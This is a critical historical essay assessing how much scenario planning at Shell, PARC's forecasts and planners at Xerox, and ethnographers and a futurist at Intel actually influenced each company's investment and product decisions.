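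In December 1973, during the embargo, Jimmy Davidson of Group Planning explained Shell's scenarios to senior officials. He recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk, and that the warning got through only over lunch. Read admitted in the first draft of the report that energy saving offered "no solution to the immediate crisis". The next government drew on the finished report in 1974 when it announced a move to "realistic" energy prices, which would raise household electricity prices by 15%. It then kept its price controls because it feared inflation.

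Heath would have heard a similar warning without Shell. Erik Drake of BP told him that oil was becoming "a political problem for Governments", not just a business matter for the companies. The Treasury owned nearly half of BP, so Drake was at least as well placed as Shell to get a hearing. Turnbull notes that other oil companies also gave governments similar warnings. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) adds that a BP study had foreseen OPEC holding back supply. She dates the study to 1967, the year of Shell's first scenario exercise.

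BP is only a rough counterfactual, because the two companies differed in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that nobody needed scenarios to see the danger. Shell's planners offered a fuller account of how producers and consumers might react, and Rothschild kept repeating it from inside the government.

### Producers and protesters

Andersson thinks the main purpose of the scenarios was this kind of influence. She also used Wack's papers, and she finds that the planners repeatedly contrasted a prosperous world of free markets, led by multinational companies, with a world of chaos and decline in which governments interfered. Anyone who accepted that these were the choices would be more inclined to leave Shell alone. In her view, the planners were addressing officials, producing countries and the public as well as Shell's own managers.

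Her reading would explain why the scenarios are hard to trace in Shell's investments, but it is difficult to test. Oil executives who sincerely believed in free markets would probably have written much the same stories even if they were the only readers.

Andersson does connect the scenarios with one kind of investment, exploration. The planners had noticed that OPEC included both rich producers with little need to pump more oil and members that needed to sell as much as possible to pay for development. She writes that this led Shell to conclude that Africa was a more promising place to explore than the Middle East. In 1974 Group Planning began interviewing managers throughout the company to shift their attention from what they had lost to exploration outside OPEC.

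Andersson's example is the Niger Delta, which fits the argument badly. Nigeria had joined OPEC in 1971, and Shell was already well established there. Newland had overseen its Nigerian operations before he became a planner. Producing countries were nationalising their oil, which gave every large Western company a reason to look elsewhere. The planners may have helped some managers accept the loss sooner, but Andersson names no exploration licence that Shell took up because of a scenario.

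By 1979 Shell's planners were also studying public opposition. In a paper on large industrial projects, they told managers that "participation, like decolonization, is irreversible". They advised the company to involve local people early and plan openly, partly to overcome resistance to its projects.

Sixteen years later Shell prepared to sink Brent Spar, a disused oil storage facility, at sea, but protests and a consumer boycott made it give up the plan. Kleiner writes in strategy+business that the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid this damage, along with some extremely costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s. He does not say which scenario he means. The 1979 paper nearly fits, because it was about how the public reacts to industrial projects, but it offered only general advice, and the managers responsible for Brent Spar may never have seen it.

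### The greenhouse effect

Shell received early warnings about the effects of burning oil. In 1966 James Lovelock, a chemist later known for his Gaia theory, wrote the company a scenario about a heavily polluted future in which people needed more and more energy to fight the pollution that energy use had caused. But Andersson found almost nothing about the environmental effects of fossil fuels in the scenario papers, and she concludes that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s.

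In May 1988 a confidential report on the greenhouse effect circulated inside Shell. Its authors accepted that burning fossil fuels could profoundly disturb the climate, and they suggested using scenarios to study what might happen. They thought the industry should work out what part to play in climate policy, but that the issues were "ones that only governments can tackle". They added that the industry also had its reputation to consider.

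The scenario planners' role in this report is unclear. Andersson attributes it to Group Planning in her text, but in her notes she credits a working group of Shell's environmental conservation committee. The committee is the more likely source, because the report is missing from the scenario papers. If so, the warning came from outside Group Planning, the department responsible for looking furthest ahead. Andersson does not connect the warning with any project that Shell cancelled or changed.

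The planners had a clearer effect on climate research outside the company. Turnbull writes that two authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, worked at Group Planning. Turnbull also writes that the panel's scenarios drew on Shell's method.

### Shell in Russia, 1994 to 2016

By 2002 Shell's scenarios included environmental concerns as a reason to sell more gas. Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, examined what the company did with this idea in Russia. Between 2002 and 2010 he conducted 26 interviews, most lasting an hour or two, with heads of scenario planning, economists and managing directors at Shell, and with outside experts. He also collected annual reports, speeches, press articles and analysts' reports. He searched all this material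 for phrases such as "our scenarios indicate" and "we believe" to establish what managers expected and when. He then compared their beliefs with the dates of Shell's investments and with the actions of other oil companies.

In 1994 Shell and its partners signed a contract for Sakhalin II, a project to develop two fields off the island of Sakhalin in Russia's far east. Shell began developing the first field, which was mainly oil, in 1996 and left the second, mainly gas, for later. By 2000 Shell owned 55% of the project.

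Shell was then writing scenarios at three levels: global ones for the world economy, "focused" ones for a country or a type of business, and project ones for a single investment. In "Business Class", one of the two global scenarios of 2002, gas gradually overtook oil, while in the other, "Prism", oil remained the dominant fuel for another two decades. The Russian scenarios differed on Vladimir Putin, who had become president in 2000. In one he was as friendly to foreign investors as Boris Yeltsin had been, and in another his government became increasingly nationalist.

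Vecchiato argues that, through these scenarios, Shell's managers gradually came to believe that the big profits would go to companies with pipelines and plants for liquefying gas, and that the Russian government would be the main obstacle to building them. In early 2003 Shell's executives asked the government for a letter promising to honour the contract. Once they had it, they went ahead with the gas field, a pipeline down the length of the island and an export plant. The project, expected to cost $10 billion, was the largest in Shell's history.

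The scenarios missed much of what happened next. The planners did not foresee that the Russian state would take full control of the gas company Gazprom and give it a monopoly on exports, that the oil tycoon Mikhail Khodorkovsky would be arrested, or that the cost of Shell's Sakhalin II project would double to $20 billion. In 2005 Shell agreed to give Gazprom a quarter of the project in return for a share in another field, but the deal stalled after Shell announced the higher cost. In September 2006 the Russian government accused the project of environmental violations and suspended its licences. By the end of December, Shell and its Japanese partners had agreed to sell Gazprom just over half of the project for $7.45 billion, which reduced Shell's share to 27.5%.

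The government then dropped its accusations and restored the licences, and exports began in 2009. For almost a decade, no other foreign company produced and exported gas from Russia. ExxonMobil, which had the neighbouring Sakhalin I project, resisted the government's demands. Russia blocked the company's planned pipeline to China in 2007, and ten years later ExxonMobil was still arguing with Gazprom about what to do with the gas. BP surrendered its rights to a Siberian field after Gazprom stopped it from exporting.

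Vecchiato concludes that the scenarios helped Shell respond even to events they had not predicted. Its managers already had the export plant and the government's ambitions in mind, so they quickly understood what the attack on their licences meant and decided that half a working project was better than a long fight. He acknowledges that one company's experience cannot prove that scenarios help companies in general. He also warns that managers who took a mistaken belief from their scenarios would probably adapt more slowly than if they had used no scenarios.

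Some of Vecchiato's interviews took place before anyone knew how the project would turn out, which makes them more reliable than the planners' memoirs. But Shell's planners had written scenarios for both answers to each question. If oil had remained the better business and Putin had welcomed foreigners, a researcher could have credited "Prism" and the friendlier Russian scenario instead. He also says that events such as Khodorkovsky's arrest strengthened the managers' beliefs. Anyone who followed the Russian news in 2003 could have reached the same view of the government without a scenario.

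The decision to build also has a simpler explanation. The gas field was already the second phase of Shell's plan, Japan was nearby and needed gas, and Shell had experience liquefying gas in Brunei. To credit the 2002 scenarios with the decision, we would want evidence that Shell had been about to drop or shrink the second phase. Vecchiato says only that its managers "likely believed" their future in the region lay in oil. The request for a government letter is a more plausible effect of the scenarios, though Shell's lawyers might have asked for one anyway, since in 2002 a Shell executive had publicly listed the Russian laws that threatened the contract.

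Shell had already spent heavily on an unfinished project when it lost its licences, and few boards would have needed a scenario to see why settling was attractive. The comparison with ExxonMobil is useful, but Vecchiato does not report what ExxonMobil's managers expected from Putin. They may have seen the same danger and decided to hold out. In 2007 industry analysts thought ExxonMobil had protected its assets better than Shell.

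Shell also gave up half of its 55% stake in Sakhalin II to settle the dispute. The project made a net profit of $4 billion in 2011, and Shell's remaining 27.5% share came to about $1.1 billion. Its original stake would have entitled it to twice as much, if Russia had let the project go ahead on those terms. Vecchiato calls the deal "very foresighted", but he was writing before 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Shell announced that it would leave the project.

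The scenarios probably affected what Shell's managers watched for in Russia, and perhaps how early they sought Gazprom as a partner. The scenarios are much less likely to have led Shell to build the gas plant.

### Scenarios and investment decisions since 2004

Shell's own staff made modest claims about scenario planning at the time. In July 2004, fourteen months after the company committed to the gas phase of Sakhalin II, three employees presented an early version of *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* at an energy economics conference in Washington. The first conclusion on their last slide was "Scenarios not fully used for investment decisions".

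The presenters proposed to improve matters by combining scenarios with real options. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a further step in a project. For example, a company might pay $50 million to explore an area and decide later whether to spend $1 billion developing it. If it finds little oil, or a hostile government comes to power, it loses only the $50 million. Such a right is worth more when the future is more uncertain, and the presenters thought scenarios could help estimate political and market uncertainty. They admitted real options were difficult to apply.

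Vecchiato believes that Shell combined the two methods at Sakhalin, because it developed the oil first, then the gas, and later planned to enlarge the plant. But companies often build large projects in stages without using scenarios. The slide is stronger evidence of Shell's general practice, since it came from people who had every reason to present the scenarios as useful. The word "fully" still allows for some influence on particular projects.

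It is just as hard to tell how much Shell's scenarios influenced its recent changes of strategy. In February 2021, two days after publishing a new set, the company told investors to expect its oil output to fall by 1 to 2% a year. In June 2023, three months after publishing another set, it said it would instead hold output steady until 2030. In between, the invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, and Shell had appointed a new chief executive, Wael Sawan, who promised shareholders higher returns. These events are enough to explain the change. Shell describes its scenarios as one input among many, which would be true whether their influence was large or negligible.

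## Xerox's planners and the inventors at its Palo Alto research centre

Shell's planners could describe a future but had no means of building it. Xerox employed separate groups to plan and to invent. Its corporate planners drew up long-range plans and studied how the world might change. From 1970, its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California built computers, networks and printers of kinds that most offices would not have for another decade. People who praise Xerox's foresight usually mean PARC, which was a laboratory, not a foresight unit.

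Xerox made its money from copiers. In 1969 it bought a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems, for $920 million in stock, according to *A History of Silicon Valley*. Its head of research, Jack Goldman, then told the chairman, Peter McColough, that a company in the computer business should have a laboratory for it. Goldman had promised Xerox's executives something of business value within ten years, but nothing in the first five.

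McColough announced that Xerox would develop "the architecture of information". His speechwriter later said that neither of them had a specific definition in mind (*Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future*, IEEE Spectrum, 1985). PARC's researchers therefore chose their own projects, and anyone with an idea had to talk colleagues into joining.

### The Pendery Papers

Don Pendery was Xerox's head planner in the early 1970s. Two decades later, in *The Early History of Smalltalk*, the PARC computer scientist Alan Kay recalled that Pendery was interested in trends and in how Xerox could "defend against" the future. Kay lost patience and told him, "The best way to predict the future is to invent it."

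In a talk reprinted as *predicting the future*, Kay tells the story differently, saying he made the remark to executives visiting California. He may have said it to both groups. The idea was not entirely new. *Alan Kay*, a collection of his quotations, also includes a similar line that the physicist Dennis Gabor published in 1963: "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented."

Pendery was unconvinced, and the argument ended with PARC's researchers writing the forecasts he wanted. *PARC Papers for Pendery and Planning Purposes* (1971), by Damouth, Urbach and colleagues, contains seven papers on the office technology of the 1980s, mostly forecasts rather than scenarios.

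Kay described a display terminal for 1980 that would, at a minimum, have a flat screen with about a million dots, weigh under ten pounds and cost little more than a television. James Mitchell imagined an office where people wrote and shared documents through personal terminals joined by cable. Gary Starkweather, who worked on printing, thought lasers had perhaps the greatest potential for putting computer output on paper.

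Many of these predictions were right about the direction of change. Richard Shoup, for example, predicted that magnetic cores, then the standard form of computer memory, would almost vanish from new designs by the 1980s, and they did. He also predicted, wrongly, that magnetic bubbles, a rival technology, would by then be at least ten times cheaper than memory chips.

The papers were less reliable about costs and dates. Mitchell estimated that a basic system would cost $3,000 to $4,000 a person in 1971 and $500 to $600 by the 1980s, excluding development. When Xerox began selling such a system in 1981, one workstation was priced at about $16,000, more than ten times his estimate for the 1980s even after inflation. That machine did far more than Mitchell's basic system, and his figures were for costs rather than prices, but an executive who had built a budget on them would have set aside far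 too little.

Kay and Starkweather also disagreed about when computer displays would replace paper, the question that mattered most to a copier company. Kay thought the change would be well under way by 1980. Starkweather, a few pages earlier, expected it at the end of the century or later. The papers don't resolve the contradiction. If Kay was right, Xerox had to replace its main business within nine years, but if Starkweather was right, it could go on selling copiers for a generation and use the money to develop something else. The planners might have given the executives a choice to make if they had turned these two forecasts into scenarios and tested Xerox's investments against both, as Shell's team was learning to do.

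### What Kay found in the old plans

In February 1978 Kay sent his colleague Don Steininger a bundle of writings about the research division's next long-range plan. In the covering memo, *a brief summary of my thoughts about Xerox's future in the info-biz* (1978), he complained that earlier plans only extended the present and added the staff Xerox expected to hire. He had searched them for the systems PARC had just shown the company's executives. As far as he could tell, none of the main ideas appeared until somebody had already "invented and built" them. PARC's personal computer, the Alto, had been running for six months before it officially entered even a short-range plan.

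Kay was lobbying for his own projects, but his account is better evidence than a recollection because he had checked documents written at the time, and a colleague could have checked them too. It shows that the research division's plans came after the inventions.

The Pendery Papers described laser printing in 1971, under its internal name, SLOT. They also suggested wiring an office with coaxial cable so that its machines could send each other addressed messages, roughly as PARC's Ethernet later did. So the researchers had told the planners about several of these ideas early on, but the ideas never reached the official plans. Kay does not say at what stage they were dropped. Part of the blame may lie with the researchers, who wrote the papers as surveys of technology and rarely said what Xerox should spend or stop spending.

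Kay's bundle also included his reaction to the seven-year plan of 1975, in which he mainly criticised market surveys. He wrote that Hewlett-Packard had commissioned one before launching a $500 pocket calculator. The survey found that few people used calculators and fewer still needed sines and cosines, so it predicted no significant market. The company sold almost a million of the calculators. The survey had counted users of desktop machines, but a pocket calculator attracts people who would never have bought the larger one. Kay thought Xerox was about to make the same mistake with computers.

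The example is fair, but he picked it after the calculator had succeeded. Market surveys must also have stopped some bad products, but people don't circulate memos about products that were never made.

Kay proposed that a seven-year plan should list the things that ought to exist at the end and give details for the first two years only. He also wanted executives to try the new systems themselves, because "WORDS WILL NOT DO". In 1978 he defined a plan as something that starts from goals and criticised Xerox's for lacking them, but in *The Power Of The Context* (2004) he attributed PARC's success to "visions rather than goals". Perhaps he meant that funders should keep to a broad vision and let researchers set the goals, but a corporate planner could have found that hard to put into a budget.

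### The laser printer

The laser printer is PARC's great commercial success, though the idea came from elsewhere in Xerox. Starkweather was working for the copier business in Rochester, New York, when he proposed using a laser to draw a page directly onto a copier's drum. George White, the vice-president he reported to, told Goldman that nobody in Rochester would listen and asked him to take Starkweather to the new laboratory in California. Starkweather already had the printer in mind when he wrote his forecast for Pendery, so the forecast cannot have prompted the work.

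Xerox nearly missed the first customers for laser printers. In 1972 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked for bids on five of them. The executive in charge, whose background was in accounting and finance, would not let Xerox bid. He reasoned that the company could lose $150,000 over the life of the contract if the printers broke down as often as the copiers they were based on. But early tests already suggested that printing wore out the machines much less than copying.

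In 1974 a product review committee had to choose between a laser printer and another Xerox design, which projected text from a cathode ray tube onto the drum. Goldman told IEEE Spectrum that about a week before the vote the committee seemed to favour the tube. On a Monday evening he commandeered a plane and flew the vice-presidents for planning and marketing to California. PARC's staff showed them the laser printer that night, and Goldman had them back for a meeting at 8:30 on Wednesday morning. The committee chose the laser.

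If Goldman's story is accurate, a senior planner helped bring about PARC's most profitable product. But he did so after watching a machine print pages, and Goldman insisted that charts and slides "aren't worth a damn" for persuading such people. Starkweather had already made the technical argument in a 1971 paper, where he wrote that a tube could put only about three million dots on its face, while a page of the quality he wanted needed ten million. The paper may have helped engineers who had read it, but Goldman does not mention it and credits the demonstration, which he had organised.

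The printer still took three years to reach customers. Goldman wanted to build it on an old copier, the 7000. A small group at PARC had already made several dozen printers this way, buying used copiers from the copier division, fitting them with laser heads and returning the unwanted optics for credit. Management insisted on waiting for the new 9000 series, which came out in 1977. Starkweather's forecast could have supported either side, because he recommended both existing copiers and those under development.

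IEEE Spectrum concluded that profits from the laser printer repaid Xerox's investment in PARC's first ten years "with interest". It gives no figures, but even former staff who were bitter about other decisions said nothing to its reporters that contradicted this conclusion. Goldman had promised something valuable within ten years, and the laser printer fulfilled that promise.

### The Alto and the word processor

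Xerox built the Alto because the executive who opposed it was away. In May 1972 Kay asked for money to build a few small personal computers for his research with children. The executive, whom Kay calls "X", refused, arguing that PARC had used up its goodwill with headquarters on a large shared computer and that a request for personal ones would only confuse people. In September two colleagues, Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker, asked Kay if he had any money. He had about $230,000 set aside for other equipment, and they offered to build his machine with it, since "X" had left for several months on a task force and they might be able to "sneak it in". Thacker had also bet someone that he could build a computer in three months.

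Charles Thacker began building the Alto in November 1972, and the first one worked the following April. Butler Lampson's memo proposing it, *why alto*, specified a mouse and a screen almost exactly the size of the page he was writing on. The memo was a kind of planning document, and the machine matched it closely, but Lampson was also one of the builders.

Kay's larger aim was a portable computer that he called the Dynabook. He had described it in *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages* (1972), which he said people should read as science fiction. He regarded the Alto, which was far too big to carry around, as a step towards the Dynabook.

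By the end of 1976 about 200 Altos were in daily use. PARC proposed that Xerox mass-produce a new version, the Alto III. "On Aug. 18, 1976, Xerox turned down the Alto III," Kay told IEEE Spectrum. The company concentrated instead on word processors from its Dallas division, including the 850. In his 1978 bundle, Kay argued that the Alto III could have replaced every Xerox word processor after the 800, and that the 850 had neither a future nor a present. GUIdebook's *Xerox xooms toward the office of the future*, a press article from the time of Xerox's later move into office automation, supports his criticism of Dallas, calling the division's machines expensive, out of date and difficult to use.

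Kay doesn't name the people who rejected the Alto III or give their reasons, but his own memo contains a good reason for rejecting it. He noted that Hewlett-Packard had announced a small computer for $20,000, less than PARC was paying just to have each Alto built. He argued that newer memory chips would make the next version much faster and more capable. He also expected that Xerox might lose money at first while it learned about the market, but complained that it was losing money on the wrong product.

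It was also a poor time for Xerox to start selling another computer. Its profits fell in 1975 for the first time in more than two decades, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Kay enclosed. An antitrust settlement that year forced the company to license its patents to competitors. IBM and Kodak were selling copiers, and Xerox had just closed the computer business it bought in 1969. An executive could have read everything PARC had written, believed most of it, and still decided against selling a new computer then.

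It is unclear whether the Alto III would have succeeded. Apple's Lisa, which had a similar screen and mouse, sold badly when it was released in 1983 at about $10,000. The Macintosh did much better a year later at about $2,500, which suggests that a more expensive machine would have struggled in 1977 or 1978. But Xerox had one of the largest sales forces in the industry and could have used those years to develop software and learn what offices wanted. Nobody at Xerox appears to have written a plan comparing the cost of launching early with the cost of launching late. Shell's planners had given their refinery managers a calculation of that kind in 1973.

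Even managers who liked a PARC machine could not always get it built. In 1978 researchers completed the Notetaker, a battery-powered computer that fitted under an airline seat. Larry Tesler spent a year flying around the country to show it to executives. They talked of buying 20,000, but first wanted him to speak to someone in Virginia and then someone in Connecticut. The people who had to agree never all met, and he gave up.

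### Futures Day and the Star

PARC showed Xerox's leaders the Alto computer, Ethernet, the laser printer and a word processor for Japanese at a meeting of the company's managers from around the world, in Boca Raton, Florida, in November 1977. PARC rehearsed the presentation on a Hollywood sound stage and hired an air-conditioning truck from the local airport to keep the computers cool. The event, known as Futures Day, cost millions of dollars, according to Bay Area Science's *How PARC Imagined the Future* (2017).

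This was what Kay had asked for in 1975, a chance for executives to experience the future instead of reading about it. Goldman said it went over very well "and the battle was won, but the patient died", because the company could not bring the systems to market.

Goldman judges the demonstration too harshly. Xerox had chosen the laser printer in 1974 and refused the Alto III in August 1976, so Futures Day came too late to affect either decision. By February 1978 Kay was praising a new Advanced Systems Department, which could launch and test a venture before the planners got involved. The enthusiasm at the Florida demonstration may have helped that department get started, though Kay does not make the connection. Many in the audience had never met anyone from PARC, and a manager who runs a copier business in Europe can be impressed by a computer without having the power to put it into production.

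Until 1976 Xerox had nobody whose job was to turn PARC's prototypes into products. It then gave the work to a development group led by David Liddle, which spent the next few years designing an office computer based on the Alto. Xerox announced it in April 1981 as the Star. It had icons, overlapping windows and a mouse, and it could send documents over the Ethernet to a laser printer.

The planners do not seem to have had much to do with the Star either. Kay listed the development group's coming products among the ideas missing from the long-range plans. His own memo fits the Star better. He recommended that Xerox begin the 1980s with a simple version of his vision that customers could not program themselves, which fairly describes what it sold. But he wrote this when the project was well under way, and elsewhere in the same bundle he mentions the group's plan for such a system, so he was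 describing a decision that others had made.

Xerox listened to PARC when it built the Star, and the product still failed. At about $16,000 a workstation, plus a network, a printer and a shared computer to store files, it was a purchase for a whole department. Four months later IBM introduced its personal computer, which started at about $1,600. The IBM machine was much cruder, but a single manager could buy one without asking many people. Customers could also buy programs for it from other companies, while Star owners depended on Xerox for theirs. The Pendery Papers had foreseen an office of connected machines, and Mitchell had warned that an uneconomical system would not survive. But the forecasts did not prepare Xerox for a cheap computer that spread one desk at a time, without a network.

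### Whether Xerox failed to listen

In the usual story, Xerox's executives ignored the inventions at PARC and gave away the computer industry, and several former researchers told IEEE Spectrum something similar. Many of them had since joined or founded competitors, and by 1985 they knew how large the personal computer market had become. But their frustration was real. Jim Mitchell remembered seeing Apple's Lisa come out when PARC had better prototypes of the same kind of system.

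The story omits the laser printer and the terms on which PARC began. Kay said that Xerox had offered ten years of "blank-check funding" and "never promised to make the stuff into products". Eventually about 1,500 Altos were in use. According to History of Computer Communications, the Alto brought Xerox disappointingly little benefit, though it did a great deal for computing elsewhere. That outcome does not prove that Xerox ignored its researchers.

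In *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* (2002), the business historian Henry Chesbrough followed 35 companies and projects that came out of Xerox's research centres. Many had left with Xerox's consent, after it decided to stop funding the work. Most had little success, but the combined stock-market value of those that went public eventually exceeded Xerox's.

In Chesbrough's explanation, the successful companies started by former Xerox researchers made their money in ways that nobody at Xerox, including the founders, had planned. Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, founded 3Com, which prospered by selling network cards for IBM's personal computer, a machine that did not exist when he left Xerox. John Warnock and Chuck Geschke founded Adobe to sell complete printing systems, but did far better by licensing their software to printer makers. Xerox was used to leasing large machines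 to offices and supporting them with its own staff, and it judged each technology by how well it suited that business.

On this reading, Xerox would have needed more than a better forecast of the technology. It would have had to let a small group sell cheap parts to its competitors' customers and change the plan several times. Chesbrough's argument has a weakness, because he already knew which companies had succeeded when he looked for their common features. A board in 1979 could not have told 3Com from the many others that would fail. Xerox might have kept a share in all of them without predicting which would succeed, and in some later cases it did something similar. In 1984, for instance, it helped finance a company that sold semiconductor lasers developed at PARC.

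The executives listened on several occasions, with mixed results. The evidence against the corporate planners is stronger. In 1971 they asked PARC a sensible question and received some very good answers, but none of the three main product decisions can be traced to what they did with those answers. The planning vice-president's trip to California came closest to influencing one.

### Watching people use a photocopier

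PARC also worked out what to build by watching people try things. Tesler was sure that the mouse was a bad idea, so he had people who had never seen a computer edit text with the arrow keys for an hour, then gave them a mouse. Within two minutes they had stopped using the keys. The result changed Tesler's mind, and afterwards most of PARC accepted the mouse for the Alto. This test has a clearer link to a design decision than anything in the Pendery Papers.

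Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who came to PARC in 1979, studied how people used Xerox's copiers after customers had complained that a new model, the 8200, was too complicated. She filmed pairs of people trying to make copies on a machine with an experimental computerised help system. Some of them were distinguished computer scientists, and they struggled too.

The help system was built on the assumption that users follow a plan, and it predicted their next step from the few actions it could detect, such as pressing a button or closing the lid. Mistakes could produce the same actions as correct use. A person who had made one copy by mistake and was starting again might appear to be moving on to the second page. The system would then give the right instruction for the wrong situation, and the user would try to make sense of it. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman argued that people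 use plans as a resource while they respond to what is in front of them, rather than simply carrying them out. The book strongly influenced researchers who design computer systems.

Journalists and business writers later credited the anthropologist Lucy Suchman with the large green button on Xerox's copiers. In their account, she discovered that people only wanted to make a simple copy, so Xerox added the button. The story became a favourite example of why companies should hire social scientists, as Intel and others went on to do. Suchman has rejected it. The button was already on the copier when she began her research, and Xerox's advertising had used it to suggest that the machine was easy to operate. Her films showed how much new users still had to work out before pressing it.

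## Intel's social scientists and its futurist

Intel took up social research in the early 1990s, about a decade after Lucy Suchman began filming copier users at Xerox. The work started in a laboratory meant to increase demand for personal computers, according to *Consumerization and Renewing Peoples and Practices Research* (2009), a paper by Intel researchers. A few psychologists and engineers there tried fieldwork as a way to criticise and inspire new inventions, and anthropologists joined them later. Kenyon reported in *The Rise of Ethnography at Intel* (2006) that by early 2006 the company employed about two dozen ethnographers, who study people by spending time with them in their daily lives, and had vacancies for eight more.

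The best known of Intel's social scientists was Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who joined in 1998. She and her colleagues studied how people already lived, and several of them worked directly with product teams. Brian David Johnson became Intel's first futurist in 2010, according to Scientific American's *Intel Futurist Discusses Data's Secret Life, the Ghost of Computing*. He tried to describe computing 10 to 15 years ahead. Intel mainly sold chips to companies that built their own machines around them, so ideas from Bell's group or Johnson could easily become hard to trace in the finished products.

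### A computer with a lock

Bell spent three years visiting families in seven Asian countries. According to Sparks (2004), Bell met Chinese people who took their mobile phones to temples for a blessing and Muslims who used theirs to find the direction of Mecca. Until then Intel had expected a new Asian middle class to use electronics much as Westerners did.

In IT World Canada's *Anthropologist goes from iguanas to Intel*, Bell said that her recommendations had led "in part" to two products, a home-learning computer for China and a community computer for rural India. The learning computer went on sale in 2005. Parents could lock it into a learning mode with a physical key, and children could practise writing Chinese characters on its screen with a pen.

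In 88 Bar's *Design + anthropology + China = parent lock PC?*, the design scholar Dori Tunstall explains the lock. Bell's team found that Chinese parents saw computers as a distraction from learning Mandarin. With a lock, a parent could see from across the room whether a child was studying or free to play games. The fieldwork could plausibly have led to the lock, because ordinary parental-control software would not have let parents see this. But Tunstall writes only that Intel "may have followed this approach", and she was using the computer to illustrate a general point about design.

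It is harder to say who commissioned the machine. In August 2005 Intel listed it among the projects of its new Channel Platforms Group, which had just opened centres in Bangalore, Cairo, São Paulo and Shanghai where ethnographers worked alongside designers and engineers. Intel did not mention Bell or name the Chinese manufacturer, and neither Intel nor Bell gave sales figures. The fieldwork probably influenced what Intel designed, but there is no evidence that many families bought the machine.

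### Features for internet cafés

Two of Bell's colleagues, Suzanne Thomas and Xueming Lang, gave a much franker account of another project in *From Field to Office* (2007). In 2006 Intel was losing sales in Chinese internet cafés, some of which had up to 1,000 computers. Its product for the cafés included software for managing the computers, but local companies sold cheaper alternatives that worked well enough. The product team asked Thomas and Lang for research. Lang, then an intern in Shanghai, did most of the fieldwork, and Thomas advised him from San Francisco.

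Intel had sorted cafés by how many computers each had. A technician who serviced cafés in Shanghai told Lang to sort them into "luxury", "common" and "dirty" instead. The researchers turned this into two groups, neighbourhood hangouts and destinations for a night out. They also found that some customers had computers at home but came to get away from their parents. One general manager was excited because he saw a new market. The product team liked the stories too, but wanted a list of what users needed.

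Lang then went away for a month to finish his degree. When he came back, the designers showed him features that they said came from the research, and he was shocked to find that they had almost nothing to do with it. He got a second chance, and the new features were closer to his findings. Soon afterwards the design lead suggested that the researchers did not need to attend any more meetings.

None of the features they recommended reached the market. Senior managers decided to sell the cafés Intel's standard high-end products, which moved the work to a different business group. Lang was still disappointed a year later and did not know why it had happened. Thomas called the result a success because the standard product met the main needs of café customers.

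Lang's view fits the evidence better. Intel would probably have offered its standard products anyway if nobody had tried to design a special one. The research could still have mattered if it had persuaded managers to drop the special product, but Thomas writes that people above her took her aside to persuade her.

### A laptop for schools

The ethnographers had more success with the classmate PC, a small laptop for schools. In mid-2006 Intel's engineers in China were planning a routine hardware update. *Taking the Driver's Seat* (De Paula, Thomas and Lang 2009) recounts that the ethnographers objected and asked for time to study schools in several countries, although this risked delaying the product. Management compromised by letting the engineers finish their update as version 1.5 while the researchers worked on a redesigned version 2.0.

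The redesign appears to be the convertible laptop that Intel (2009) announced that January. Its touch screen swivelled so a child could use it as a tablet. In Experientia's *Ethnographic research informed Intel’s Classmate PC*, Lila Ibrahim, who managed the business group, credited ethnographic research with showing that students responded well to tablets and touch screens.

This is the strongest case at Intel, because the engineers' plan shows roughly what the company would have built without the researchers. De Paula and his co-authors were describing their own success, but Ibrahim's statement supports their account. Other manufacturers already sold laptops with swivelling touch screens, so the researchers' task was to persuade Intel that schoolchildren needed one. The older design stayed on sale beside the new one, and neither account gives sales figures for the two versions.

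In the same period, the researchers helped Intel win a partnership with China's Ministry of Information Industry to develop computers for farmers. They spent two weeks with officials in villages in Henan province. One official saw no point in interviewing farmers, saying they "knew nothing about technologies". The researchers had already studied rural China for more than a year, and admit the trip was mostly a demonstration to impress the ministry. In September 2007 Intel launched a rural computer with the Chinese manufacturer Haier, and a ministry official said 300 farmers were taking part in the Henan project. The trip probably did more to win the partnership than to shape the computer.

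Most of the group's products for particular countries did not last. Intel judged success by the number of units sold, and a computer for one country's farmers or students could rarely sell enough. De Paula and colleagues write that this preference for volume "repeatedly stamped out" locally viable products. By 2008 Intel had centralised product decisions, and the regional centres no longer designed their own products. The ethnographers moved on to defining products for the whole world, which gave them more influence but less reason to study the local differences they had been hired to find.

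### From a vision to a chip

Johnson's job was to influence products much earlier. Intel needed five to ten years to develop a new platform and its products, according to Display Daily's *Intel Looking to Design the Future*, so its engineers had to choose features for customers whose habits they could not yet observe. Johnson explained his method in Scientific American's 2012 *Intel Futurist on Why We Should Not Fear the Future*. He started with the work of Intel's ethnographers, added technical research and statistical modelling, and built models of what using a computer would feel like in a given year. He then discussed these models with customers, universities, governments and the military, and turned them into requirements for Intel's chips.

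He called this process futurecasting. In *Brian David Johnson on Futurecasting, Threatcasting, and Building Our Children’s Robots*, Johnson (2017) adds that he might produce as many as 30 futures from the same research and look for patterns among them. He would then work backwards from the good and bad ones to decide what an organisation should do now and in five years.

Johnson used science fiction to make a general trend specific. A "science-fiction prototype" is a short story about, in his words, "a person in a place with a problem". If fieldwork showed that families shared one television and hated typing passwords on it, Johnson might imagine a set in 2019 that recognises each viewer's voice. He might then write a story about a family who do not want recordings of their conversations to leave the house. Engineers could turn the family's worry into a requirement that the television recognise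 voices without using the internet. A chip designer would have something to build and test only once the engineers specified a circuit that does this within half a second on less than one watt of power.

The timetable was tight even by Johnson's account. In an interview that gives the current year as 2011, he told Scientific American that he was working on 2019. A chip due that year could still have used his ideas if it took five years to develop, but if it took ten, development would have started two years before the interview.

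Johnson said such stories often formed part of the final product specification, the document engineers build from. This would be strong evidence if a specification were public. When the interviewer asked for one example of a hardware product his work had helped to design, he did not name a chip, and talked instead about the questions Intel now asked and a book in which he had imagined televisions, phones and computers working together.

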